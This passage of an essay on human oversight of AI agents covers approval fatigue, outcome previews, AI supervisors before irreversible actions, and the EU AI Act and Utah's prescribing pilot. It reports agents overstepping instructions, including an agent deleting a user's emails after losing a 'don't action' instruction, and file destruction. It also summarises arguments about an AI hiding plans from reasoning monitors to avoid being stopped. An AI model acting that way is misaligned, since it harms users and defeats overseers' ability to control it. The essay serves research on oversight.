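A better explanation is that some of the actions seemed useful. Confirming a flight is what a helpful assistant might do, and a lounge pass may be more tempting on the way to the airport than in the abstract. Before the simulated day, participants had said how an assistant should handle various actions. Rule-writers later approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that matched something they had said it should never do. They may have changed their minds or not noticed that the action was outside the job. The earlier questions described each of these actions as one the user hadn't asked for, but people had to remember that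 themselves when they answered the prompts.

If people found the actions useful, some of these approvals were not mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach when the job did not require it, even if the person wanted it. Someone who is glad to be offered $12 travel insurance has not failed as an overseer by accepting it.

The study can't rule out that people failed to grasp what an action would lead to. The prompts described immediate effects but left out later ones. For example, a burglar could learn from a public post about a trip that the house is empty, and an old timesheet may matter in a dispute over pay. The study had no comparison group that got help imagining such effects. But a general weakness of imagination can't explain the gap between the three groups, since they all read the same descriptions.

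Something in the designs must explain that gap, but they differed in several ways at once. People with automated review knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, which may have made them more alert. Rule-writers saw a prompt because their own rule required one, and may have felt that the rule was already protecting them. This is speculation, as Yan did not ask people for their reasons. Participants' ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably between the groups, so feeling in control did not indicate how much overreach they stopped.

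### After fifty prompts

Software developers see many more prompts than Yan's participants did, and over time they may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

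Testers who had barely started already approved 83 percent of the dangerous commands. If tiredness caused the whole decline after that, it added about 12 percentage points. The testers may have brought the habit of clicking "allow" from their everyday work, or not cared about a test environment that contained nothing of theirs. Some may have misunderstood the command. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. Anthropic published it to justify letting software approve most actions by default, and that software blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

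Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of individual prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. This suggests they can still be critical when a decision seems worth the effort, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Approval rates also rise over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

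Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers were approving more and commenting less. That inference is weak, because better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the researchers did not measure whether the agents' code had improved.

Many developers say they approve permission requests without reading them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Among those 107, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said of work due in three hours, "I'm not going to read anything". The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour,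 so the true figures may be worse.

The same practitioners did think about consequences when a request looked risky. More than three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and interviewees considered whether they could undo an action. One relied on backups to recover from mistakes. The manager who approved the deletion of the customer records also relied on backups, but hers lasted only 30 days. As her case shows, people can consider the right kind of risk but stop thinking about it once something reassures them.

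### Careless, unwilling or unable?

It is hard for an observer to tell whether someone is inattentive or unwilling to check, but the person sometimes knows. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One knowingly accepted work without checking it and called this "more of a discipline problem" than a problem of awareness. Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". A reminder to check might help the second person, but the first was already aware of not checking.

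The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The researchers told participants that passing the tests proved little and let them open the full requirements at any time, but participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

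They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. More effort may have helped, but part of the extra time went to repairing the defects they found. More skilled programmers also did better, with beginners fixing 17 percent of these defects and advanced programmers fixing 57 percent.

To find such a defect, a person often has to think of an unusual case in which the code would fail. Someone who didn't think of one might have hurried, or might have worked carefully and still failed to think of one. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, because Dissanayake and colleagues did not compare people who received a hint with people who had the same amount of time but no hint.

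A visible failure seemed to restore people's attention briefly. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had failed its tests, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Damaged files and a deleted inbox

Reports of real damage show the same mixture of causes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes 105 reports of mishandled files in which user review played a part. If automatic approval and uninformative prompts account for all 105, 74 involved only automatic approval, 25 only an uninformative prompt, and six both.

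A better-worded prompt would not have reached people who had turned prompts off, but it might have kept some of them from doing so. The researchers conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. In one example, the coding agent Codex asked a user to approve a long line of script that would replace a word in a file. The user could also choose not to be asked again about "sed -i", a command for editing files. People have little reason to read prompts that don't tell them what will happen, and when they stop reading, they know even less about what they are approving.

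The reports can't show how common these failures are. They come from bug trackers, forums and other places where people complain or warn others, and 83 of them describe a weakness that had not demonstrably hurt anyone. They also aren't evidence against failures of imagination, because the researchers sorted problems with user review into only two causes, automatic approval and uninformative prompts. They had no category for someone who read a clear prompt and failed to foresee the damage.

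Automatic approval isn't always careless, either. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. They watch the agent work instead of checking its actions in advance. This works when people notice damage in time and can repair it, but 40 percent of the file reports with a known outcome described losses that were at least partly permanent.

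In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Connecting it to her much larger main inbox triggered a technical process that removed her instruction, according to Dataconomy. Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show her asking what was going on while the agent kept deleting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

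Yue had not approved anything, so her case is often a poor fit for the lessons people draw about careless approval. She was paying attention and wanted to be asked, but the agent never asked. Foresight would have helped only if she had known that a large inbox could make the agent lose her instruction. In 28 of the 290 file reports, instructions also dropped out of an agent's working context during a long session. An "ask" rule like those in Yan's prototype would not depend on the agent's memory, because separate software enforces it. The rule would have prompted Yue, provided the software recognised the tool as one that deletes things.

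### How much is left for imagination to explain?

These findings can all be explained without a failure of imagination. Lack of attention is enough to explain many of the bad approvals in everyday coding. If people have switched off approval prompts or stopped reading them, it doesn't matter how well they could have pictured the harm. Lack of will, meaning that people didn't mind the action or wanted it anyway, could explain much of what they approved in Yan's simulated day.

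These studies can't rule out failures of foresight, because none of them gave people the same facts and varied only the help they had in foreseeing an outcome. In the experiment with matched facts by Hossain and colleagues, people who spent about half a minute on each decision still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests when the consequence was stated. Inattention may explain some of those approvals too, but less obviously than it would for a developer on the fiftieth prompt of a session.

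Yan's simulated day could provide a direct test. Half the participants would see a question beside the request to announce the trip publicly, such as "Who might learn that you're away from home?" The question adds no fact that participants couldn't work out themselves. If it led fewer people to approve the post, but they still allowed the requested message to their roommate, then some people probably don't think of the risk without a prompt. If approvals stayed the same, asking people for their reasons could show whether they had considered the risk and accepted it. Sessions would have to be short so that participants didn't get tired and skip the question.

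This gives designers a reason to reduce the number of prompts before trying to improve each one. The researchers who collected the damage reports built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, so the user can look once at what changed instead of repeatedly guessing what commands will do. During the task, it prompts the user only about sensitive access that can't be undone, such as reading a password. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and giving work a second review when one person has approved a long run of it.

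Yan suggests that software could also learn from repeated decisions. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could propose a rule that allows them. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because the user may just have been tired or in a hurry. Yan would have the user confirm each proposed rule. But that confirmation is another prompt, which a tired user may approve without reading, and the effects of a rule last much longer than those of a single approved action.

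## Showing overseers simulated outcomes before they decide

An approval prompt usually shows a person one step, even if the agent has already compared several ways of continuing after it. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, March 2026) proposes "simulation-in-the-loop", in which the agent shows the person those possible futures before they approve anything. The paper argues that people now have to work out a step's later effects in their heads, which is tiring and often goes wrong. It does not include a user study.

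### A one-hour layover

He and Lim describe an agent that is planning a trip to several cities and proposes a route with a one-hour layover. The user sees that the route is cheaper than the alternatives and may well approve it. With their method, the screen would also show that the short layover carries a 30 percent risk of delay, and that a later flight with a longer layover avoids this risk but costs $50 more. Another option is a flight into a different airport, which the user had not considered.

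Whether the later flight is worth $50 depends on what a delay would cost her. If that cost is D, the tight connection costs her 0.3 × D on average, so the later flight is better when

0.3 × D > $50

or when D is more than about $167. A traveller who would miss a $400 concert should pay for the later flight, while one with no plans for the evening might not. The answer also depends on the simulator. If the true risk is 10 percent, the threshold rises to $500, and the concertgoer should keep the tight connection.

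The preview gives the traveller new facts about the size of the risk and the other flights. It may also remind her of delays, which she knew about but had not considered. Only the reminder helps with imagination, and to measure its effect separately, a study would have to give both groups the same facts. Hossain and colleagues did this, but they did not show anyone a range of futures.

### How far, how many and how detailed

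A designer first has to choose how much time the preview should cover. A longer preview covers more consequences, but its errors accumulate and people have more to read. A one-week preview would have looked harmless to the manager who approved deleting 40,000 customer records, because the company keeps backups for 30 days.

The designer also has to choose how many futures to show. A single future is easy to take in but can lead people to overlook other possibilities. Showing several lets people compare them but can be overwhelming, and near-identical futures add nothing. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) presents a branching display for policymakers, who can intervene in a simulated crowd and compare the outcomes. The number of branches grows quickly, since three options at each of four steps make 81 futures.

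As with simulated hindsight in training, a few examples can hide a risk. If a trip has a 30 percent risk of delay, five simulated trips would all arrive on time about one time in six, so the screen should also show how often each outcome occurs.

The designer has to choose how much detail to simulate. Running an agent's code in a copy of the system gives detailed results but takes time. A language model can sketch the outcome faster, but He and Lim warn that it may invent things, leave out important dependencies or be too optimistic.

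### What people do with previews

Nobody seems to have tested this proposal on people approving an agent's actions. *Foresee* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came closest, but it previewed the consequences of people's own actions. Twenty-four people painted on a tablet, played a survival game and mixed a cocktail while wearing a headset that displayed instructions. In one version, the headset also showed a "What if ...?" question beside a generated picture of a mistake, such as putting soda in the cocktail shaker.

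In the painting task, people with these previews completed more of the work without a recorded error than people with basic instructions. They also did better on a quiz than people with instructional videos but no previews. The evidence is weak because only eight people did each task with each kind of guidance and the analyses were exploratory.

An earlier pilot with six people suggests a problem with previews that look far ahead. No participant explored the later steps during a task. One thought comparing methods was useful but said that, while working, "I do not want to think about these things." When the researchers kept the picture of the mistake on screen instead of hiding it behind a button, the last two participants said they checked it before acting. Generating a picture typically took about 10 seconds, slightly longer than people in Yan's experiment spent on a whole approval decision.

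Other studies show that people like previews. In *ShellVis* (2026), participants could use a sandbox (a sealed-off copy) to see what a script would do to their files before running it for real. All of them gave this feature the highest rating for helpfulness, and one said they could "very confidently run the entire script". These ratings don't show whether participants made fewer mistakes, and more confidence helps only if the sandbox is accurate.

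Almost all the students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) disliked an agent sending an email without showing it to them first. But students who wanted to confirm the email did not want the agent to interrupt them while it searched for files. *Assistant or Actor?* also notes that previewing every step may be impossible when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

A preview of a long task also has to predict what the overseer will do later. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), people read replays in which a simulated version of themselves, based on their past chats, worked with different coding agents. Some found their simulated self too formal or wordy, or thought it kept insisting on a request they would have dropped.

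### Predicted effects and observed effects

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, compared predictions of a command's effects with the results of a trial run. A language model decided whether a coding agent's commands could take effect. In 102 tasks, a routine command ran a tool that also deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

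| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in a sandbox | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicted effects prevented about as much harm as observed ones, with a difference of only four tasks. But with predictions the approver still blocked 63 of the 102 safe twins, compared with one after a trial run. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. A person who received worrying predictions about most harmless commands might refuse too many of them or stop taking the predictions seriously.

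Trial runs work only for actions that a designer can safely try in a copy. The sandbox in this study had no network access, because nobody can take back data once it has left the machine. A tool can also behave differently when it runs again after the trial, for example if its effects depend on the date. Nobody can try a traveller's connection in advance, so a preview has to be a prediction.

Predictions tend to get worse as they cover more steps. If each step has a 95 percent chance of being right, and one wrong step makes the rest wrong, a 20-step prediction will be entirely right only 36 percent of the time.

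*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models, now outdated, on tasks involving websites and desktop software. Shown a screen and an action, the models picked the correct next screen from two options 77 to 86 percent of the time. When they had to write a plan for a whole task, 50 to 65 percent of the plans matched how the software worked. The two sets of scores can't be compared directly, because the tests differ in length and guessing alone would score 50 percent on the first.

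Giving the models relevant tutorials raised the second result to between 85 and 95 percent. This suggests they mainly lacked facts about the particular software and could connect the steps once they had those facts. However, the researchers had also taken the correct procedures from tutorials, so the models may partly have copied the answers.

### Agents that looked ahead and did no better

Even accurate previews don't help someone who uses them badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) tested nine AI models with access to a world model, a system that predicts the result of an action. In four sets of tasks, including puzzles, navigation and robot control, the world model was an exact copy of the environment, so an agent could try a move there before making it for real.

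Average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models and did not change for one. It rose only for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, by 1 and 2 points. GPT-5's largest gain was in a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling in, where its success rate rose from 77 to 89 percent.

GPT-5 used the world model in only 21 percent of these tasks, while Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of them and did worse. When the researchers required agents to simulate every action first, average success fell on every kind of task. The models also answered questions about images, with a video generator as the world model. GPT-5 never used the generator, and average accuracy changed by no more than a point for any model.

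Qian and colleagues describe three ways the agents misused foresight. The agents simulated the wrong things or asked vague questions, misread the results, and got stuck replanning after each simulation without making progress. Agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often, though they may have run more because the task was hard.

Agents also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it. If the guess was wrong, a plausible simulation could make them more certain of it. The researchers suggest simulating several competing guesses and keeping the one that best fits what the agent observes.

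Newer models may use simulations better, since only the two newest models in the study improved. The study did not test people, but they could misuse a simulator in a similar way. The manager might worry that some customers will want to log in again. After simulating a month of logins and finding no problem, the manager might approve the deletion with more confidence than before.

### A second AI before each irreversible action

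A company could also have another AI predict the consequences. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this in October in the simulated back office of an online shop, where AI workers handled tasks such as refunds and recalls. Before each irreversible action, such as issuing a refund or sending an email, an AI supervisor saw everything the worker had done so far. It could let the action proceed or, only once per run, replace it. It did not know whether the run would end in failure.

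The researchers could restore the shop to the moment of each intervention and see what would have happened without it. They let the worker continue five times after the supervisor's replacement action and five times after the original action. If the worker succeeded four times with the replacement and once with the original, the intervention had raised the success rate by 60 percentage points.

| Supervisor | Interventions in 62 failing runs | Average change in success rate, failing runs | False alarms in 25 succeeding runs |
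|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | +45.5 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | +43.5 points | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | +35.5 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | +32.9 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | +30.6 points | 3 |

The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run, but more than half of the replays after their interventions still failed. They were much better at noticing that a run was going wrong than at fixing it with one action.

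The false alarms did no harm on average, and success on the runs that were going to succeed anyway rose by 0 to 0.8 points. But the researchers had kept only successful runs that the worker could repeat at least four times out of five, so these workers were likely to cope with an unnecessary interruption.

Averages can also hide interventions that made things worse. In a companion test, models read a complete failed run and proposed one correction. For one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount, and the worker then succeeded in none of five replays, compared with three of five without the change.

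A model that was good at explaining a failure was not always as good at preventing it. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections in the companion test raised success by 45 points, but its live interventions in the same runs raised it by only 31. It often intervened early in a live run to make the worker read another document or order, and the worker could still make its mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no statistically significant difference between the two.

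DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced two-thirds of the failing runs, but it was also one of the two best supervisors. Reviewing each irreversible action beforehand, with thousands of tokens of reasoning, seems to have helped it catch mistakes that it makes as a worker. If so, those mistakes may be due as much to inattention as to a lack of ability.

In the test, 71 percent of the runs were heading for failure. If only 1 percent were, a supervisor with DeepSeek's error rates would raise about 12 false alarms for every failure it caught. If a company passed every alarm to a person, approval fatigue could soon return.

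Canale and Soulis tested whether supervisors notice mistakes under known rules. The worker could read the shop's written policies, and a program checked every refund to the cent. Some tasks involved a product recall, but it had already been announced. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a supervisor would have refused to delete customer records because a recall might happen later.

### Problems that nobody asks about

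Overseers can also monitor an AI's reasoning for dangerous plans. In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that this fails when the danger is a side effect. He compares humanity to the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people were building nearby and probably weren't thinking much about it. An AI that designs a fusion generator might cause people's deaths without thinking about killing them. An overseer could read all its thoughts and find no plan to kill anyone, so she would have to predict the deaths from the design herself.

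Commenters on the post disagreed. Buck argued that people will try to stop an AI from taking power, so an AI that succeeds has probably thought about what they will notice. Rohin Shah added that an AI running on computers people control has to reject easy plans that would give it away, such as asking for more resources. Overseers might see signs of this in its reasoning or during its training. Wentworth replied that people might resist so ineffectively that the AI would have little reason to think about them.

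Buck also suggested asking the AI whether people would be happy with the results of its proposed action. Wentworth gave three reasons why this might fail. Organisations may never ask. The AI may give a plausible answer that has nothing to do with what it knows, because nobody knows how to train it to do otherwise. And people don't know which questions to ask. Asking whether they will be happy can miss effects that they would never notice but would hate if they did.

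Ramana Kumar expected such questions and pointed out that researchers are already working on the second problem under the name "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it knows. Another commenter, leogao, explained that this would help if the AI knows about a harmful side effect but doesn't care, because an honest report would reveal it. It wouldn't help if the AI hasn't foreseen the side effect either.

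William_S proposed rewarding an AI for critiques that convince people they would be unhappy with a plan's outcome. The critic could raise problems nobody had asked about. It might also learn to make good plans look bad, so William_S thought people would need further checks, such as a debate between AI systems.

Buck's and Shah's objections apply to an AI that people would try to stop. They are weaker in ordinary oversight, where an agent can cause harm even when it has nothing to hide. The appliance company's agent never considered recalls, so the manager could have read all of its reasoning without finding a warning. Wentworth's argument is more convincing for cases like hers than for the extinction scenario he had in mind.

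### Can a simulator show what nobody thought of?

A simulation can sometimes reveal consequences that nobody thought to look for, if it carries out the action and reports everything that changed. In one of the tasks used by Wu and colleagues, a user asked an agent to run a routine database update. The trial run showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, because the command also deleted three tables, and the approver blocked the command.

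Other simulators show only what their designers chose to measure. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system that tests repairs to online services on a simplified replica. Over 60 simulated seconds, it records changes in response time, error rate and the amount of work each service handles. If the manager had tested her deletion on a system like this, she might have seen slightly faster searches and no errors.

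A complete list of changes to the customer database would not have helped her either, because she already knew the records would disappear. A wider simulation that included the nightly copy to the mailing system and ran until the backups expired could have shown that no addresses were left. That would help a manager who had thought of recalls but trusted the backups, but one who had never thought of recalls might not see why the missing addresses mattered, because the simulation would include a recall only if somebody had added one.

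Someone who has run a recall, a critic like the one William_S proposed, or a tool that lists possible harms could suggest adding a recall to the simulation. The simulator could then simulate the consequences of each suggested event. He and Lim hope people will discover hidden constraints for themselves by exploring simulated futures. But a simulator can miss the same things as the planning model, so suggestions should also come from people or records outside that model, such as the company's history of recalls.

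## Two legal designs: Article 14 of the EU AI Act and Utah's prescribing pilot

The appliance company can decide for itself whether to add a recall to its simulation, but lawmakers may set the rules for oversight when AI systems could seriously harm the public. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to build certain systems so that people can understand, question and stop them. A pilot in Utah lets an AI prescribe acne treatments. The AI can choose from only a few treatments, and doctors check every prescription at first, then fewer as results come in. This leaves overseers with less to foresee than Article 14, which relies on their understanding of the system.

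### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, such as medical devices. An amendment passed in 2026 postponed both dates.

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Before releasing a system, the provider (the company that develops it) must build in oversight measures, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, or both.

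The fourth paragraph of Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". An agent that tidies a customer database would probably not count as high-risk, but the manager who approved the deletion is still a useful test case. In this table, she has enough time and all the relevant facts on her screen.

| Overseers must be able to | Failure this addresses | Why the manager could still approve |
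|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations | Missing facts | She understands the agent but doesn't think of recalls |
| Monitor it and detect anomalies | Missing facts, inattention | The agent is working normally |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Inattention | The agent's claim that the records are "unused" is accurate |
| Interpret its output correctly | Missing facts | She knows exactly what the agent will delete |
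| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Lack of power to act | She sees no reason to refuse |
| Interrupt it with a stop button or similar | Lack of power to act | The deletion will have finished long before a recall |

Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Awareness may do little to reduce that bias. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the hidden defects despite a similar warning.

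Even a manager who overcame the bias could miss the recall. If she distrusted the agent and checked its claim that nobody had opened the records for two years, she would find that the claim was true, and the check would give her no reason to refuse.

The powers to override and stop a system matter because people who notice a problem can't always act on it. Summer Yue could see her agent deleting her emails, and a stop button would have helped her. It would not help someone who hasn't yet noticed anything wrong.

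None of these duties directly addresses a failure to think of a consequence. The duty to understand the system comes closest, but it covers the AI system, and the recall letters depended on the nightly copy and the 30-day backups, which belong to the company's other software. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, but they have to do much of this before release, when, according to Collingridge's dilemma, consequences are hardest to predict. A provider is also unlikely to know that one of its customers keeps 3,000 addresses in a single table.

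Article 14 addresses scale only indirectly, by requiring oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks". A provider must therefore build stronger safeguards for a more dangerous system, but nobody has to tell the overseer how many people her decision could affect or show her a smaller case for comparison. A provider who fails to grasp the scale of a harm may also choose safeguards that are too weak.

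### Two people checking one face

The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

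A second reviewer helps most with careless mistakes. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But the second review adds little if a blurred image misleads them both.

Both reviewers also answer the same question, whether the faces match. The rule doesn't require either to consider what will happen to the person if they are wrong. A second reviewer also gives weak protection against a harm that few people would think of. If nine in ten of the manager's colleagues would not think of recalls, two of them working separately would both miss the problem 81 percent of the time. One reviewer from the department that handles recalls would probably do better.

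### When is real oversight possible?

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that laws and standards confuse oversight with control. In the paper's terms, control acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight mostly happens afterwards or at the level of policy, and it detects failures, repairs damage or changes incentives. By these definitions, the stop button in Article 14 is control.

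Control requires either a person who can judge an action in time or limits that someone has defined in advance. A fuel injector pump works too quickly for anyone to supervise, so engineers build the limits into it. This works because they know the pump and the conditions it will run in. Manheim and Homewood think that, at least until researchers develop better methods, it is impossible to design controls that limit failures if the context changes or the system can do almost anything.

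They also object that the Act assumes human oversight is effective without offering evidence. In their view, a person whose job is to approve what a computer has already decided provides only a "veneer of human oversight". They don't measure how often this happens, but the approval experiments give their objection some support. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, although they could have refused.

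Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This test is stricter than Article 14's list of abilities, since an overseer could have all of them and still prevent no harm. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

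They recommend several layers of oversight. A radiologist might correct one AI-written report, while a developer watches for declining performance across many patients and a compliance officer orders retraining in response to patients' complaints. The developer could help with scale because she would see totals instead of single cases, but those totals would include only the harms that somebody had thought to record.

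Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents make oversight even harder. Their fieldwork includes a computational biology laboratory where scientists test whether agents can do ordinary research tasks. They conclude that people can intervene usefully only if they know what an agent can do, can see what it is doing, and can control it, so a pause button alone is not enough.

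They also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent. Automation bias could become a bigger problem as agents improve. Users may become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they could not have prevented.

The fieldwork shows how oversight breaks down, but it doesn't compare people who meet these conditions with people who don't. The conditions also concern the agent. A user with a good mental model of it can anticipate its mistakes, but the manager needed to think about what her own company might have to do next year.

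### Leaving the details to standards

Article 14's generality is defensible because the article applies to systems as different as a hiring tool and a medical device, and a detailed rule that suited one could be useless for the other. Lawmakers can set a general duty to design for oversight and let technical standards explain how to fulfil it for each kind of system. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, already has a guideline on Article 14 that includes a section on standards.

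A standard could go well beyond the wording of Article 14. It might require the overseer's screen to show who depends on whatever the system is about to change, how many of them there are, and two older cases for comparison. It could also require providers to mix known harmful requests with harmless ones and report how many of each the overseers refuse. That would bring Article 14 closer to the test Gaube and colleagues propose.

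Manheim and Homewood find this arrangement worrying because it leaves standards bodies to work out what meaningful oversight is. Those bodies have few proven methods for addressing failures of imagination. Hossain and colleagues could not establish that even stating the consequence plainly reduces unsafe approvals. A committee under pressure to finish might choose requirements that are easy to inspect, such as a training certificate and a stop button.

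### A short list of acne treatments

Utah's pilot began on 5 October 2026 under an agreement with the company Nolla Health. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review). Patients describe their health and upload photographs of their face, which the AI analyses to recommend a treatment, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Patients then check in every week.

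According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe acne pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must also block patients or refer them to a person if they are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, have severe acne, or have a known reason to avoid the treatment.

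The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets a 12-month pilot and bars Nolla from using its exemption from the normal rules outside the approved proposal. Nolla also can't exclude liability for medical harm in its terms of service. This gives the company a financial reason to look for harms when it might otherwise lack the will to do so.

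A doctor reviewing an AI that could prescribe anything would have to consider thousands of drugs and their interactions. In this pilot, she has to consider only a handful of familiar creams and gels. Writing the list still took foresight, but the people who wrote it had decades of medical evidence, and outside clinicians reviewed the proposal before the state signed. They were in a much better position to anticipate problems than someone with ten seconds to answer a prompt.

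Doctors check less as the pilot grows. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives these stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
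| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription. The limits on patient numbers in the early stages also cap the scale of any harm, so nobody has to predict it correctly.

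The 95 percent requirement measures whether doctors agree with the AI, not whether patients do well. If the AI and the doctors overlook the same problem, they will still agree. The figure also depends on which doctors the company asks. An earlier Utah pilot uses an AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of its renewals, and agreement rose to 97 percent after a second doctor's review, according to ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*. Only the second figure would meet Nolla's standard.

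### What 500 patients can reveal

The requirement of no serious adverse events does depend on outcomes, but 500 patients are too few to reveal a rare one. If a harm affects a proportion p of patients, the chance that it appears at least once among n patients is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a harm affects 1 patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once among 500 patients is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent. So about six times in ten, the pilot would reach its third stage without anyone having seen the harm. KSL describes the second stage as covering about 500 further patients, which would bring the total to 600 and the chance to 45 percent. The state would need about 3,000 patients for a 95 percent chance of seeing the harm at least once.

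This assumes that patients and doctors recognise every case. If they link only half of them to the treatment, the chance among 500 patients falls to 22 percent. The cases they miss become harder to find in the third stage. If five prescriptions in a month cause harm that nobody reports, a 10 percent sample will miss all five 59 percent of the time.

An average across drugs can also hide a problem with one of them. Doctronic's refill pilot originally moved to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. If a drug made up 2 percent of those, doctors would have checked it only about five times. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the state has removed two drugs from the list.

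Waiting for outcomes works even less well when harm takes time to appear. The first two stages can be over in 12 weeks, so a side effect that takes six months to develop would appear only after doctors had stopped checking every case. In a related objection to the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that people who get refills without a new assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the board's letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

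Acne treatment could also have a slow effect. Clindamycin is an antibiotic, and heavy use of antibiotics helps resistant bacteria spread. Counting side effects among 500 patients would not reveal this, because the people harmed might never have used the app.

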